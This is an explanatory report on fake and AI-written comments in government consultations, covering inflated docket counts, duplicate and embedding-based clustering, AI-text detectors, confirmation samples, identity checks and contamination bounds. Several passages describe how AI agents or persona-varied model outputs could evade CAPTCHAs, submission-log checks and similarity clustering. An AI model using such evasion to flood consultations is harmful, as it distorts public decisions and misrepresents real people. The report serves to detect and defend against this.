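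The same reasoning supports using comments or posts for alerts, but only while the bias stays roughly constant, and contamination often makes it change. When someone starts a bot campaign, the data changes suddenly even though opinion hasn't, and a system built to detect sudden changes will raise a false alert.

The errors were larger in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the international version of the Facebook survey with one by the polling firm CVoter between May and September 2021. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses a week and overestimated first doses by 37 points on average. CVoter's survey had a median of 2,700 and overestimated them by 14 points. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for CVoter's.

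A smaller, designed survey can also be badly wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) checked 34 German survey estimates of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed from the official rate by more than chance would explain, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. An agency that commissions a survey instead of counting comments will probably get a better estimate, but it shouldn't treat the result as exact. It also can't check the result against official records, as the paper did for vaccination, because no register exists of what people think about a proposed rule.

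### When the count itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the agency knows how many comments it received. Even that was doubtful on Regulations.gov, because the form field that Marcum and Haddad used to inflate a count accepted any number from 1 to 999,999. A single attachment could add almost a million comments to a docket, the public file for a proposed rule.

The General Services Administration removed the field in September 2026. Six days later it relabelled the count as submissions received, including unpublished ones, but it did not correct the old totals. In late October the docket that Marcum and Haddad had tested still showed 1,037,743 submissions received and 4,477 posted, and the White House grants proposal showed 496,606 received and 164,654 posted.

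To find out whether other people had inflated counts too, Marcum and Haddad randomly sampled 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. The strangest exception was a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model. Such orders usually draw a handful of comments, but this one showed 656,575 received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated the count, but they can't think of another explanation.

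A large gap can also have an innocent cause. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. For its rule on which waters federal law protects, the site lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, including 47 such representative letters. An AI system that reads totals from the site therefore can't rely on either number, because the received total is far too high for the grants proposal and the posted total is probably far too low for the water rule.

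### What the law asks of the decision-maker

For US rulemaking, the law largely settles which use matters, because an agency must answer the significant points but need not weigh how many people made them. The Administrative Procedure Act entitles interested people to submit "written data, views, or arguments", and Mendelson adds that an agency can't legally refuse to consider comments that express only a view. But the agency doesn't have to count those views as votes, because it must consider many things besides public preference. It can read 50,000 objections to a rule, explain why it disagrees, and adopt the rule anyway.

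An AI tool for rulemaking therefore has to be good at finding points that need an answer. A tool that only counts support and opposition may help staff sort a large file, but it does little of the work the law requires.

UK courts judge consultations by the Gunning criteria, named after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to respond properly, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 2014. Ministers don't have to follow the majority of respondents, and they didn't on vape flavours. The criteria don't mention fake responses, but a public body that relied on a total it had good reason to doubt might struggle to show that it had taken the real responses into account.

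### Whether volume should count for anything

Officials in both countries may still consider the number of comments, though people disagree about whether they should. Mendelson thinks it deserves some attention. Many rules depend on values, such as how to balance recreation against mining on public land, or how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to a wheelchair user's dignity. Elections rarely settle these questions, because candidates don't campaign on individual rules. A large number of comments can reveal resistance that staff had overlooked, or a widespread misunderstanding. Mendelson also sees no reason to dismiss a comment because an advocacy group suggested the wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs.

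Volume can also indicate how strongly people feel. A yes-or-no poll gives equal weight to someone with a passing preference and someone who expects to lose a job. An official who wonders whether a rule will survive the next change of government also has good reason to care how many people the rule's supporters can mobilise.

Counting comments favours organised groups. Marcum and Paine found that rulemakings on Regulations.gov averaged about 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The increase came from more frequent mass mobilisation on a small number of rules, not from agencies opening more dockets. A group with a large mailing list and a one-click form can easily outnumber people who would lose more from the rule but have nobody to organise them. Groups can also buy comments, as the broadband industry did in the FCC case for about 50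 cents each, and AI makes each additional comment cheaper still.

Mendelson's case is strongest where the comments work as an alert. In the airbag rulemaking, the department learned from the comments that something was wrong, then used another method to find out what. It did not need an accurate percentage. If officials do need one, they can commission a random survey and use the comments to decide what to ask. Using the number of comments to measure political strength is harder to defend now, because one person with a script could produce as many as a well-organised group without being able to turn out voters.

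### Attempts to set rules

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work, issued a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), it covers reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, and software that removes duplicates. It also encourages agencies to be open about how they treat such comments and to tell the public what kinds of comment would help most. That last step takes almost no effort, and if an agency announces that it wants evidence and won't count votes, anyone planning to send fake votes has less to gain.

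The Conference also invited organisers to file a mass campaign as a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. This suits an agency looking for arguments, because staff read the text only once. But the signatures are harder to check, because the organiser submits them as one list, without a separate technical trace for each person. The Regulations.gov field that anyone could inflate was presumably meant for such filings.

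While the Conference was drafting its recommendation, campaign groups worried that it would group authentic mass comments with fraudulent ones. In Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they welcomed the attempt to separate real comments from fake ones but feared the draft might still "denigrate" mass comments as disruptive.

The Conference is studying the subject again. In April 2026 it sought consultants to examine how agencies receive, analyse and respond to comments, including their use of contractors and AI, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). It then issued a public request for comments on 26 October. Agencies are already using AI tools, but any recommendation on them is at least a year away because the Conference's members will not meet to consider the project until December 2027 or June 2028.

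A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), addresses some of the same issues. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it on 13 July 2026, according to the House's record. The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments in a form that both people and software can read. An AI system could use those labels to keep a campaign separate from other comments, without guessing from similar wording.

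Each agency would adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments instead of labeling them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report within two years on how common these comments are and how to identify them.

The bill has a large gap because it does not require agencies to check that the person named on a comment sent it. Comments sent under other people's names were the main complaint in Southern California and in the first reports from New Mexico. A paid worker who typed strangers' names into a form would pass the bill's test, because the worker is human. An AI agent that filed a comment at its user's request might fail, even though the comment was authentic. The bill's definition of a computer-generated comment has a similar weakness, since it depends on whether software produced most of the substance. If a nurse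 gave a chatbot her own notes to write from, the comment would probably fall outside the definition. If she asked the chatbot for reasons to oppose a rule, agreed with them and signed the result, the comment might count as computer-generated.

The original bill also let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment with the number of copies received. The committee's chairman, James Comer, left that option out of his *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). Posting one copy would have made dockets easier to read, but it would have hidden the other senders' names. People in the FCC case discovered the misuse by searching for their own names.

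Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that changes to the bill had addressed the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 recorded that the vote split along party lines, with Republicans in favour. The bill does not appear to have advanced since, and it would need to pass both the House and the Senate to become law.

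## Checking who is behind the submissions

In January 2026, officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, told auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they could not identify comments written with the help of AI. The IRS had no policy on such comments or on mass campaigns, according to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (July 2026). Detecting AI text would not have shown who sent a comment, though. To find that out, an agency has to examine how the comment arrived, compare it with others, or contact the person named on it. Some of these checks take an analyst an afternoon, while others need a national identity system.

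A check can miss a fake comment, which adds a false opinion to the record. Flagging a real comment as fake is just as serious, because it can remove a genuine opinion and label the person who holds it a fraud.

### Submission records

The easiest evidence to collect is the technical data that a web server records automatically. These records expose crude scripts, like the one the UK health department caught. They are much less useful for detecting an AI agent that opens the form in an ordinary browser, pauses between pages and connects through rented home internet lines. They also make real people look suspicious when they share an office connection, or when an advocacy group forwards their comments from its own server, as may have happened in New Mexico.

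A burst of comments can be authentic, since many people respond just before a deadline and a campaign may email its members on the last afternoon. An analyst can compare the burst with the agency's earlier consultations, or ask the organiser when the email went out. A 71-question form apparently completed in two seconds is far better evidence of fakery than a burst.

### Exact copies

Finding identical texts takes almost as little effort. A program converts each text to lowercase, removes extra spaces, reduces the result to a short code and looks for matching codes. This finds template letters, which may all be authentic. The comment-integrity bill in the U.S. House of Representatives calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process".

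The IRS has software that finds identical and near-identical comments, but it bought the software to support litigation and has used it on only about five proposed regulations. Officials told GAO that loading the comments and setting up accounts can take longer than sorting the comments by hand. The software did help with a 2023 proposal that has 44,821 posted comments and covers digital asset transactions, such as sales of cryptocurrency. Some commenters reported using AI, while others complained that people were spamming the agency with AI-written text. IRS officials said AI makes copies harder to find because it words each person's comment differently, even when everyone is making the same point.

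GAO recommended that the IRS set procedures for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury, the IRS's parent department, disagreed. It said its existing guidelines reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO replied that the IRS manual gives no specific guidance on mass comments.

The Treasury has a point about past rules, since officials said they had enough staff to finish the one on digital assets, and another on hydrogen tax credits with 29,989 comments, without much delay. GAO is concerned about the future, when there may be many more comments and fewer obvious copies. But a policy focused on detecting AI would save little work, because IRS officials say they must consider every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it. Staff would probably benefit more from instructions on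 what to do when someone says she never sent a comment submitted under her name.

### Grouping comments by meaning

To find comments that share an argument but not their exact words, analysts group them by meaning. The usual method has four steps:

1. Turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An AI model called an embedding model does this, and it gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
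2. Compare the vectors. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they have little in common.
3. Group the texts. The program can start with each comment in a group of its own, merge the two most similar groups, and repeat until no two groups are more similar than a chosen threshold.
4. Inspect the groups. Someone reads a sample from each large one and compares it with the submission records.

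For two vectors a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the model turns "This tax will ruin my shop" into (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), "My store can't survive this levy" into (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and "Vaping harms teenagers" into (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The first two have a similarity of 0.98, although they share hardly any words. The first and third have a similarity of 0.28. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would group the two shopkeepers and leave the third comment on its own.

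A very high similarity threshold groups only lightly edited copies of the same text. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) used a threshold of 0.65 to sort AI-written opinions into categories, and at that level a group contains statements of roughly the same view. Thousands of strangers who all think a tax will feed the black market should therefore end up in one group. Such a group shows that people agree, which they may do without anyone having organised them.

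AI rewording makes the threshold harder to choose. The reworded FCC comments kept the same sentence structure, so Jeff Kao could find them. A language model can also change the order of the arguments, the examples and the supposed author's life story. Yao asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how far apart their opinions were. Giving a model an occupation in one sentence, such as elementary school teacher, spread the opinions much further apart. The increase was 2.5 times that of the best simple alternative. The alternatives included asking for diverse views and raising the model's randomness setting. Longer biographies added little to the spread.

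A sender might therefore need only a list of jobs to scatter a campaign's comments across many groups. Yao was studying simulated opinion and did not test evasion, so the effect on a real set of comments may be smaller. An analyst can lower the threshold to regroup the scattered comments, but this will also include more comments from real people who happen to agree.

*DOCKET* (2026), which links 42.3 million US comments to the rules they addressed, offers another possible clue. It asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared their answers with real comments. The answers sounded like public comments, but they mostly made claims that governments and industry had made, and rarely those that unions, advocates or individuals had made. Giving the models personas did not help. An analyst might therefore check more closely when a thousand comments supposedly from individuals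 all make the arguments a trade association would make. But real people who ask a chatbot for help may produce the same pattern.

Undetected rewording also takes up staff time, because each version looks like a new comment that may need an answer. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that this could appeal to advocates who only want to delay a rule.

### Accounts and networks

If people have to register before they comment, an agency can also check when each account was created, which email provider it uses, and whether the same accounts keep appearing together. On social media, analysts can also check who follows whom and which accounts post the same link within seconds of each other. Checking these patterns catches an operator who reuses accounts to save money, but not one who uses each account only once. It also wrongly flags real groups, such as members of a vaping forum who all register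 on the evening that someone posts a link to the comment site.

Some analysts feed such signs into a classifier that estimates how likely each account is to be a bot. The classifier's error rate in one setting is a poor guide to its error rate in another. A new account with a single post looks odd on a social network, but it is normal on a consultation site, where most people register to answer one question. If 18,480 genuine people answered a consultation, wrongly flagging even 1% of them would label about 185 people as bots.

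### The dispute over the EU's tobacco tax

In autumn 2025, the European Commission consulted on higher minimum taxes on cigarettes and the first EU-wide taxes on e-cigarettes. It received 18,480 responses, most of them opposed to the plan, and people have argued since about who sent them.

Impact Unfiltered, a consultancy that supports tobacco control, concluded that tobacco interests had automatically generated about half of the responses, according to the French National Committee Against Smoking's *A public consultation on the revision of the tobacco taxation directive* (2025). The committee's account relies heavily on how often responses repeated the same arguments. Nearly 8,000 claimed that higher taxes would encourage illegal trade, and more than 6,000 mentioned "harm reduction", the idea that smokers benefit from switching to less dangerous products. Laurent Huber, director of the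 American group Action on Smoking and Health, noted that 7,770 people had made the illegal-trade argument anonymously and during office hours, and called this "a strategy orchestrated by the industry".

None of this is good evidence of automation. The argument about illegal trade is an obvious one for anyone who opposes a tobacco tax, and a shopkeeper may well respond during office hours.

The Commission's own statement was more cautious and did not mention bots. David Boublil, an official in its tax department, told a seminar in January 2026 that some contributions had "probably been submitted in a coordinated manner" and did not necessarily represent individual opinions (Ressese, 2026, *Health groups*). Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* also reported a more serious allegation, describing thousands of largely anonymous responses in the final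 hours and apparently fake ones in the names of public health experts.

*Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion article in The Critic, argues that the submissions came from ordinary consumers, citing an analysis by the website Clearing the Air. The website found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. It counted fewer than 1,500 uses each of "harm reduction" and "illicit trade", and only 133 responses came through copy-and-paste pages. It accepted that consumers and retailers had shared the link and sometimes suggested what to write, but considered this normal campaigning.

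Both analyses come from interested parties. The consultancy that runs Clearing the Air receives money from a group that lobbies against restrictions on newer nicotine products, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*. The Critic describes Impact Unfiltered as an offshoot of the School for Moral Ambition, and says its two employees came through an internship paid for by the anti-smoking philanthropist Michael Bloomberg.

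The two sides may also have counted different things. A respondent who wrote that the tax would help the black market made the illegal-trade argument without using the phrase "illicit trade". That could explain much of the gap between nearly 8,000 and fewer than 1,500, though it explains less of the gap for "harm reduction". Since the responses are public, both sides could settle this by publishing their search terms.

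A University of Bath study, *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), analysed 18,477 of the responses with methods like those described above, and its researchers labelled 1,000 by hand. It found several large groups of near-identical submissions, especially in countries with active tobacco or nicotine lobbies. This conflicts with Clearing the Air's finding of little repetition, but the study's abstract doesn't give the groups' size or the threshold used to form them. The study supports the claim that someone organised part of the response, but it doesn't show that the respondents were fake.

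The Critic emphasizes that respondents needed an account with an email address and two-factor verification, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone. This makes automation harder, but it proves only that someone controls the account. A person could still register with a throwaway address and type in an oncologist's name. The allegation about health experts is therefore still open, and it is the easiest one to test because the Commission could ask the experts.

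By March 2026, several groups that had taken part were asking the Commission for its evidence. Fernando Fernández Bueno, a cancer surgeon who speaks for the Platform for Tobacco Harm Reduction, told Ressese that the Commission should investigate any fraud openly, and that casting doubt on every contribution without detailed evidence would undermine trust in consultations. UNITAB Europe, a tobacco farming group, argued that associations normally help their members respond. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, but the complaint is fair, because a real vaper who reads that "some" responses were suspect can't find out whether the Commission meant hers, or defend herself if it did.

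The European Commission handled a similar surge better in 2018. Groups of e-cigarette users had urged the roughly 50,000 supporters of their petition to answer a consultation. It received 11,388 valid responses. The Commission's *Tobacco public consultation 2018* treated the citizens' answers as mainly the views of people who support vaping, without calling them fake or mistaking them for a cross-section of Europeans. The same treatment would suit most of the 2025 responses, but not any sent under another person's name.

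### What AI-text detectors can and can't tell

AI-text detectors used to be unreliable, but the best are now very accurate on long English texts that are either entirely human or entirely AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given only a written instruction, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human-written English texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the general models, which have no connection to the company, did about as well.

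Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. Desai and colleagues report that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At those rates, checking all the posted comments on the IRS's digital asset rule would cost about $1,200 with Sol or $17,000 with Pangram.

These error rates may not hold for a typical consultation. The documents averaged 751 words, while a comment may be only two sentences long. The false-positive figures also exclude texts in other languages, so they are little help in predicting how often a detector would wrongly flag responses in Dutch or Portuguese.

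Text that a person wrote and AI edited is harder to classify, partly because there is no agreement on how much editing should count. One set of test documents included texts in which AI had changed a median of 2% of the words. In a sample of 860 documents, the best model identified AI prose built on human ideas 81% of the time, and one specialised detector identified it 48% of the time.

How an agency treats "mixed" verdicts therefore matters a lot. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero rarely flagged human essays as "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted low-confidence results, GPTZero's rate of false flags rose about tenfold. Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that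 an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human.

Small tests can't establish how often a detector wrongly flags human texts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still make no errors on a sample of 200 about 13% of the time.

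#### How much public comment is AI-assisted

The amount of AI text varies widely between settings. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and estimated that AI had helped to write roughly 18% of the text by August 2024. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the AI detector Pangram on 144 comments from two FCC proceedings and found two that were fully AI-generated and another 11 that showed some sign of AI. Most of those comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so they are a poor guide to campaigns aimed at the general public.

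The highest figure comes from a different EU tobacco consultation, held in 2026 on product and advertising rules. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram and judged 35% to be almost certainly written entirely by AI, including 71% of the 786 Dutch responses. They traced most of the Dutch responses to Your Voice Your Choice, a tool belonging to the tobacco company Philip Morris International, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026).

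#### Why the detector answers the wrong question

DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) called these responses "fake", but the way the tool worked makes that doubtful. A customer in a tobacco shop scanned a code on a poster and answered questions about smoking habits and policy preferences. The tool then wrote a first-person response that the customer could send to the Commission. Philip Morris told Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, that users could edit the text and had full control over what they sent. If so, these were authentic, AI-assisted responses that together formed a mass campaign.

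The tool was still heavily slanted. Eleven of the 12 concerns users could select led to arguments against stricter rules. Of 370 responses the investigators confidently linked to the tool, only six supported tighter regulation. In at least 50 cases the tool added arguments the user had not chosen, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). A smoker who sent the response without reading it may have told the Commission something she doesn't believe. An official could reasonably accept that she opposes the rules but disregard how often each argument appears.

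Pangram's 71% did not reveal any of this. The journalists learned how the responses came about by finding the tool and testing it.

Discarding AI text would hurt some of the people who are hardest to reach in consultations. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked people to write mock comments on a proposed policy, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model found the task easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher, whatever the writer's education. By their own account, the model didn't improve their understanding of the policy. Some may therefore have signed polished arguments they only partly understood, but they were still real people taking part.

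Newer detectors try to judge who came up with the ideas as well as who wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol identified the source of the ideas correctly about 90% of the time. This is closer to what an agency wants to know, but people often adopt arguments from newspapers and friends, and they can adopt one from a chatbot too. The same difficulty applies to a California bill, SB 1159, which would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and would make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public". That is sensible for an AI agent acting alone, but an agency that used a text detector to apply it would end up ignoring residents.

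### Asking the people named

The most direct way to find out whether someone sent a comment is to ask them. The South Coast air district in California did this after a review of wording and technical data raised suspicions, but very few people replied. An agency that wants to rely on a confirmation sample needs to take more care than the district did.

The agency should start by finalizing the list of submissions and drawing names from it at random. If staff instead choose comments that look odd, the results will apply only to odd-looking comments. Staff can draw separately from each large group, such as supporters who sent a form letter and opponents who wrote their own, as long as they draw at random within each group. They should check both sides of the debate in the same way.

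Staff then need several ways to reach each person. An email to the address on the comment may go to whoever faked it, who can simply confirm it, and AI makes it easy to write hundreds of such replies. A letter to an address from the electoral register, or a call to a listed number, is more likely to reach the person whose name is on the comment. The letter shouldn't reveal the person's opinion, because it may be opened by someone who doesn't know it, such as a husband in the case of an abortion rule or a landlord in the case of a rent rule.

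The wording of the question can suggest an answer. "Did someone fake a comment in your name?" encourages people to say yes. A neutral version would show the comment once the person has responded and ask which statement fits best: I sent it, I agreed to let an organisation send it, I did neither, or I don't remember. The second option is essential because without it, people who signed a petition may deny an authentic submission.

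Most people will not answer the first message. Staff should send reminders by a different route, then pick a random sample of those who still haven't replied and try much harder to reach them, by phone or in person. If they turn out to be mostly real senders who were too busy to reply, the agency should not treat a missing reply as a sign that a submission is fake. It should record "no reply" separately from "no such person at this address", which is much stronger evidence of a fake.

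It would also help to include some people who certainly sent their comments, such as those who repeated the same points at a public hearing. The share of them who answer "no" or "I don't remember" gives a rough idea of how many denials in the main sample are honest mistakes.

A confirmation sample is good at finding misattributed comments, but it can't check anonymous ones and has trouble detecting invented people whose mailboxes the sender controls. For the EU tax consultation, the Commission already has an email address for every account, so it could question a few hundred respondents at modest cost. The published arguments on both sides rely instead on the wording and timing of the submissions.

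### Identity checks

All the checks so far apply to comments that have already arrived. An agency can also require people to prove something before it accepts their comments, which affects every respondent, including the great majority who have done nothing suspicious.

| Check | What it establishes | What gets past it | Whom it may keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Someone controls the mailbox | Throwaway addresses | People who miss the message |
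| CAPTCHA | The sender can solve the puzzle | AI agents and paid puzzle-solvers | People with poor sight or old devices |
| Postcode or a question about the person's stake | Very little, unless staff check it | Any program that makes up an answer | Few people |
| Verified login, such as a government digital identity | A particular person's account sent the comment | Stolen or borrowed accounts | People without documents, and those who fear being named |
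| Personhood credential | One real person's credential sent the comment, without revealing whose | Credentials that people sell or lend | People who can't obtain or use one |

Email confirmation works better if the system holds each comment until the recipient clicks a link. In New Mexico, the emails only notified people that a comment had been submitted under their names. Requiring a click would have kept the false comments out unless someone approved them.

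Verified login protects much better against stolen names, but it also gives the government a list of who said what. A nurse who wants to report that her hospital breaks a safety rule may stay silent, and an undocumented immigrant who wants to comment on an immigration rule may too. Regulations.gov lets such people comment anonymously.

Removing names protects people less than it used to. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users. Without web access or a list of suspects, the model named the right account 69% of the time. It recognises writers whose work it probably saw in training, so people who rarely write online are much safer. An agency that uses such a model to sort comments should not ask it who wrote the anonymous ones. The agency also could not use the model to confirm most people's names, because most people have written too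 little online for it to recognise their style.

A personhood credential is meant to prove that someone is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant is real and doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a secret key stored on the applicant's phone. When she comments in a consultation on a proposed rule, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a validly signed key without revealing the key. The phone also combines the key with the consultation's name to make a code. If she comments twice in the same consultation, the codes match and the agency can see the repeat. Her code is different in each consultation, so nobody can use the codes to link her comments across consultations and build a record of her opinions.

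Such a system would make it very hard to invent 90,000 respondents, but how well it works depends on who issues the credentials. With several issuers, one person may collect several credentials. With only one, anyone it wrongly rejects is shut out completely. A credential also doesn't show that its owner holds the opinion she sends. A company could pay people for the use of their credentials, though it would need a real person for each comment. A county also can't use credentials to tell locals from outsiders unless they include a place of residence.

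The think tank Demos has pointed out that barriers to bots also stop people. Some people are more likely to be stopped than others. Someone with a new phone, a passport and a free evening will get through almost any check, while a shift worker who shares a phone may give up. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that relies on public campaigns, told Planning Magazine that new guardrails would discourage people from taking part. The South Coast district is nevertheless considering human verification for every submission.

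Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in the same article, prefers light checks such as postcodes, because people worry that their data will leak. Such checks may be enough for a local consultation on bike lanes, but they would not stop a determined campaign. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at Berkeley, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. A personhood credential would do this without requiring people to trust the agency to delete their names.

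An agency that only wants arguments and facts can accept anonymous comments and check the claims that matter. Stronger identity checks make sense when the number of people commenting affects the decision, but the agency could still make verification optional and report verified and unverified comments separately. However, people willing to verify their identity may hold different opinions from those who aren't.

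The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends more public hearings and regular surveys of people agencies already know are real, such as those who have used a government service. An agency that draws names from its own records doesn't have to check whether a bot invented them, and it can survey people who would never fill in a consultation form.

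## Estimating opinion when an unknown share is fake

Even after careful checks, an agency will have comments it can neither confirm nor reject. It may still want to know how many of the real senders support its proposal. The answer depends on how many comments are fake and which side those comments support. The agency rarely knows either, but it can work out which answers remain possible.

### The mixture equation

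The calculation uses four shares, each between 0 and 1:

- p is the share of all comments that support the proposal, which anyone can count.
- e is the contaminated share.
- t is support among authentic senders, which is what the agency wants to know.
- q is support among the fakes.

Authentic comments make up 1 − e of the file and contribute (1 − e)t to the observed support. The fakes make up the rest and contribute eq. Therefore

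p = (1 − e)t + eq

and, solving for t,

t = (p − eq) / (1 − e)

Suppose the agency knows e but has no idea which side the fakes took. If every fake supports the proposal, q is 1 and t is as low as it can be. If every fake opposes it, q is 0 and t is as high as it can be. The bounds on t are therefore

(p − e) / (1 − e) ≤ t ≤ p / (1 − e)

A share can't be negative or exceed 100%, so a lower bound below 0 becomes 0 and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1.

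The agency in the earlier example received 10,000 comments, 4,000 for its rule and 6,000 against. If it knows that 3,000 are fake but not which ones, it can calculate only a range for real support. If all the fakes are supporters, 1,000 of the 7,000 real senders support the rule, or 14%. If all the fakes are opponents, 4,000 of the 7,000 do, or 57%. The true figure could be anywhere in between. Collecting more comments would not narrow the range, because a file of ten million with the same p and e has the same bounds.

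The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived these limits for any data with a limited share of errors in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which the journal *Econometrica* published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They showed that an analyst needs only an upper limit on the share of errors, not its exact value. An agency confident that at most 30% of its comments are fake can still report a range of 14% to 57%, because any smaller share gives a narrower range inside that one.

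Their example used US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households, and in its published data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. Among the households that had answered in full, that share must have been between 44.8% and 58.6%, and the median income between about $25,500 and $33,000. The same method would work for a consultation that asked how large a fine should be. If up to 30% of the answers were fake, the authentic median would lie between the 35th and 65th percentiles of all the answers.

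The bounds also give a test for a reported majority. If a share m of comments takes one side, that side keeps its majority among authentic senders as long as the fake share e is below 2m − 1. A 60% majority therefore holds if the fake share is below 20%, and a 52% majority holds if it is below 4%.

The bounds are reliable only if the assumed ceiling on the share of fakes is high enough. Horowitz and Manski quote a statistics textbook that puts gross errors in routine data at 1% to 10%. That range may be sensible for a household survey, where mistakes are mostly accidents. But an analyst who assumed that at most 10% of responses to the UK vaping consultation were fake would have put genuine support for restricting disposable vapes between 10% and 21%, far below the department's figure of 79.6% after removing the bots.

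A misattributed comment carries a real person's name but somebody else's opinion. If an agency wanted the views of everyone named in its file, it would have to allow for the people whose names were misused holding any opinion at all. The range would then be p − e to p + e, or 10% to 70% in the example of 10,000 comments. Agencies usually want the views of people who chose to comment, so the narrower bounds are normally the right ones. Even an exact value of t would describe only those people, who may differ a lot from the public.

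### How secure the UK result is

In the UK consultation, the health department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses, so e is 76.5%. Bot Mutiny, citing Maani and Gilmore's study, reported 81.3% opposition to restrictions on disposables across the whole file, so support, p, was 18.7%. The 81.3% seems to include "don't know" answers, since outright opponents come to about 80.7%, but this doesn't change p.

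If the department had known only that 76.5% of the responses were fake, genuine support could have been anywhere from 0 to about 79.6%. The upper bound is 0.187 divided by 0.235.

The department could also see the answers in the flagged responses. More than 99.9% of these responses opposed restrictions, so q is almost zero and t is at the upper end of its range, 79.6%. The department got the same figure by deleting the flagged responses, but this doesn't independently confirm it, because both calculations assume that the department flagged the right responses.

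Outsiders can't check the flags, but they can calculate how many would have to be wrong to change the result. Of the 27,921 responses the department kept, about 22,225 (79.6%) supported restrictions and 5,696 opposed them or didn't know, a lead of about 16,500. The majority would disappear only if about 16,500 of the flagged responses, or 18%, came from genuine opponents.

It is very unlikely that 16,500 people were wrongly flagged. All of them would have had to submit data that didn't fit the form's path and leave all 27 free-text boxes blank, and nearly all would have had to answer only three of the 71 questions. A few hundred wrongly flagged people is much more plausible, and would barely change the percentage.

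The calculation assumes that everyone whose response the department kept answered the question on disposables, but people could skip questions, and the UK government gave its percentages as shares of those who answered. If only 25,000 had answered, the lead would have been about 14,800, and 16% of the flagged responses would have had to be genuine, which would still be a very large error.

The department could also have missed some fakes. If those opposed restrictions, genuine support was higher than 79.6%. Supporters would lose their majority only if about 16,500 of the 27,921 responses the department kept (59%) were fake responses in favor of restrictions.

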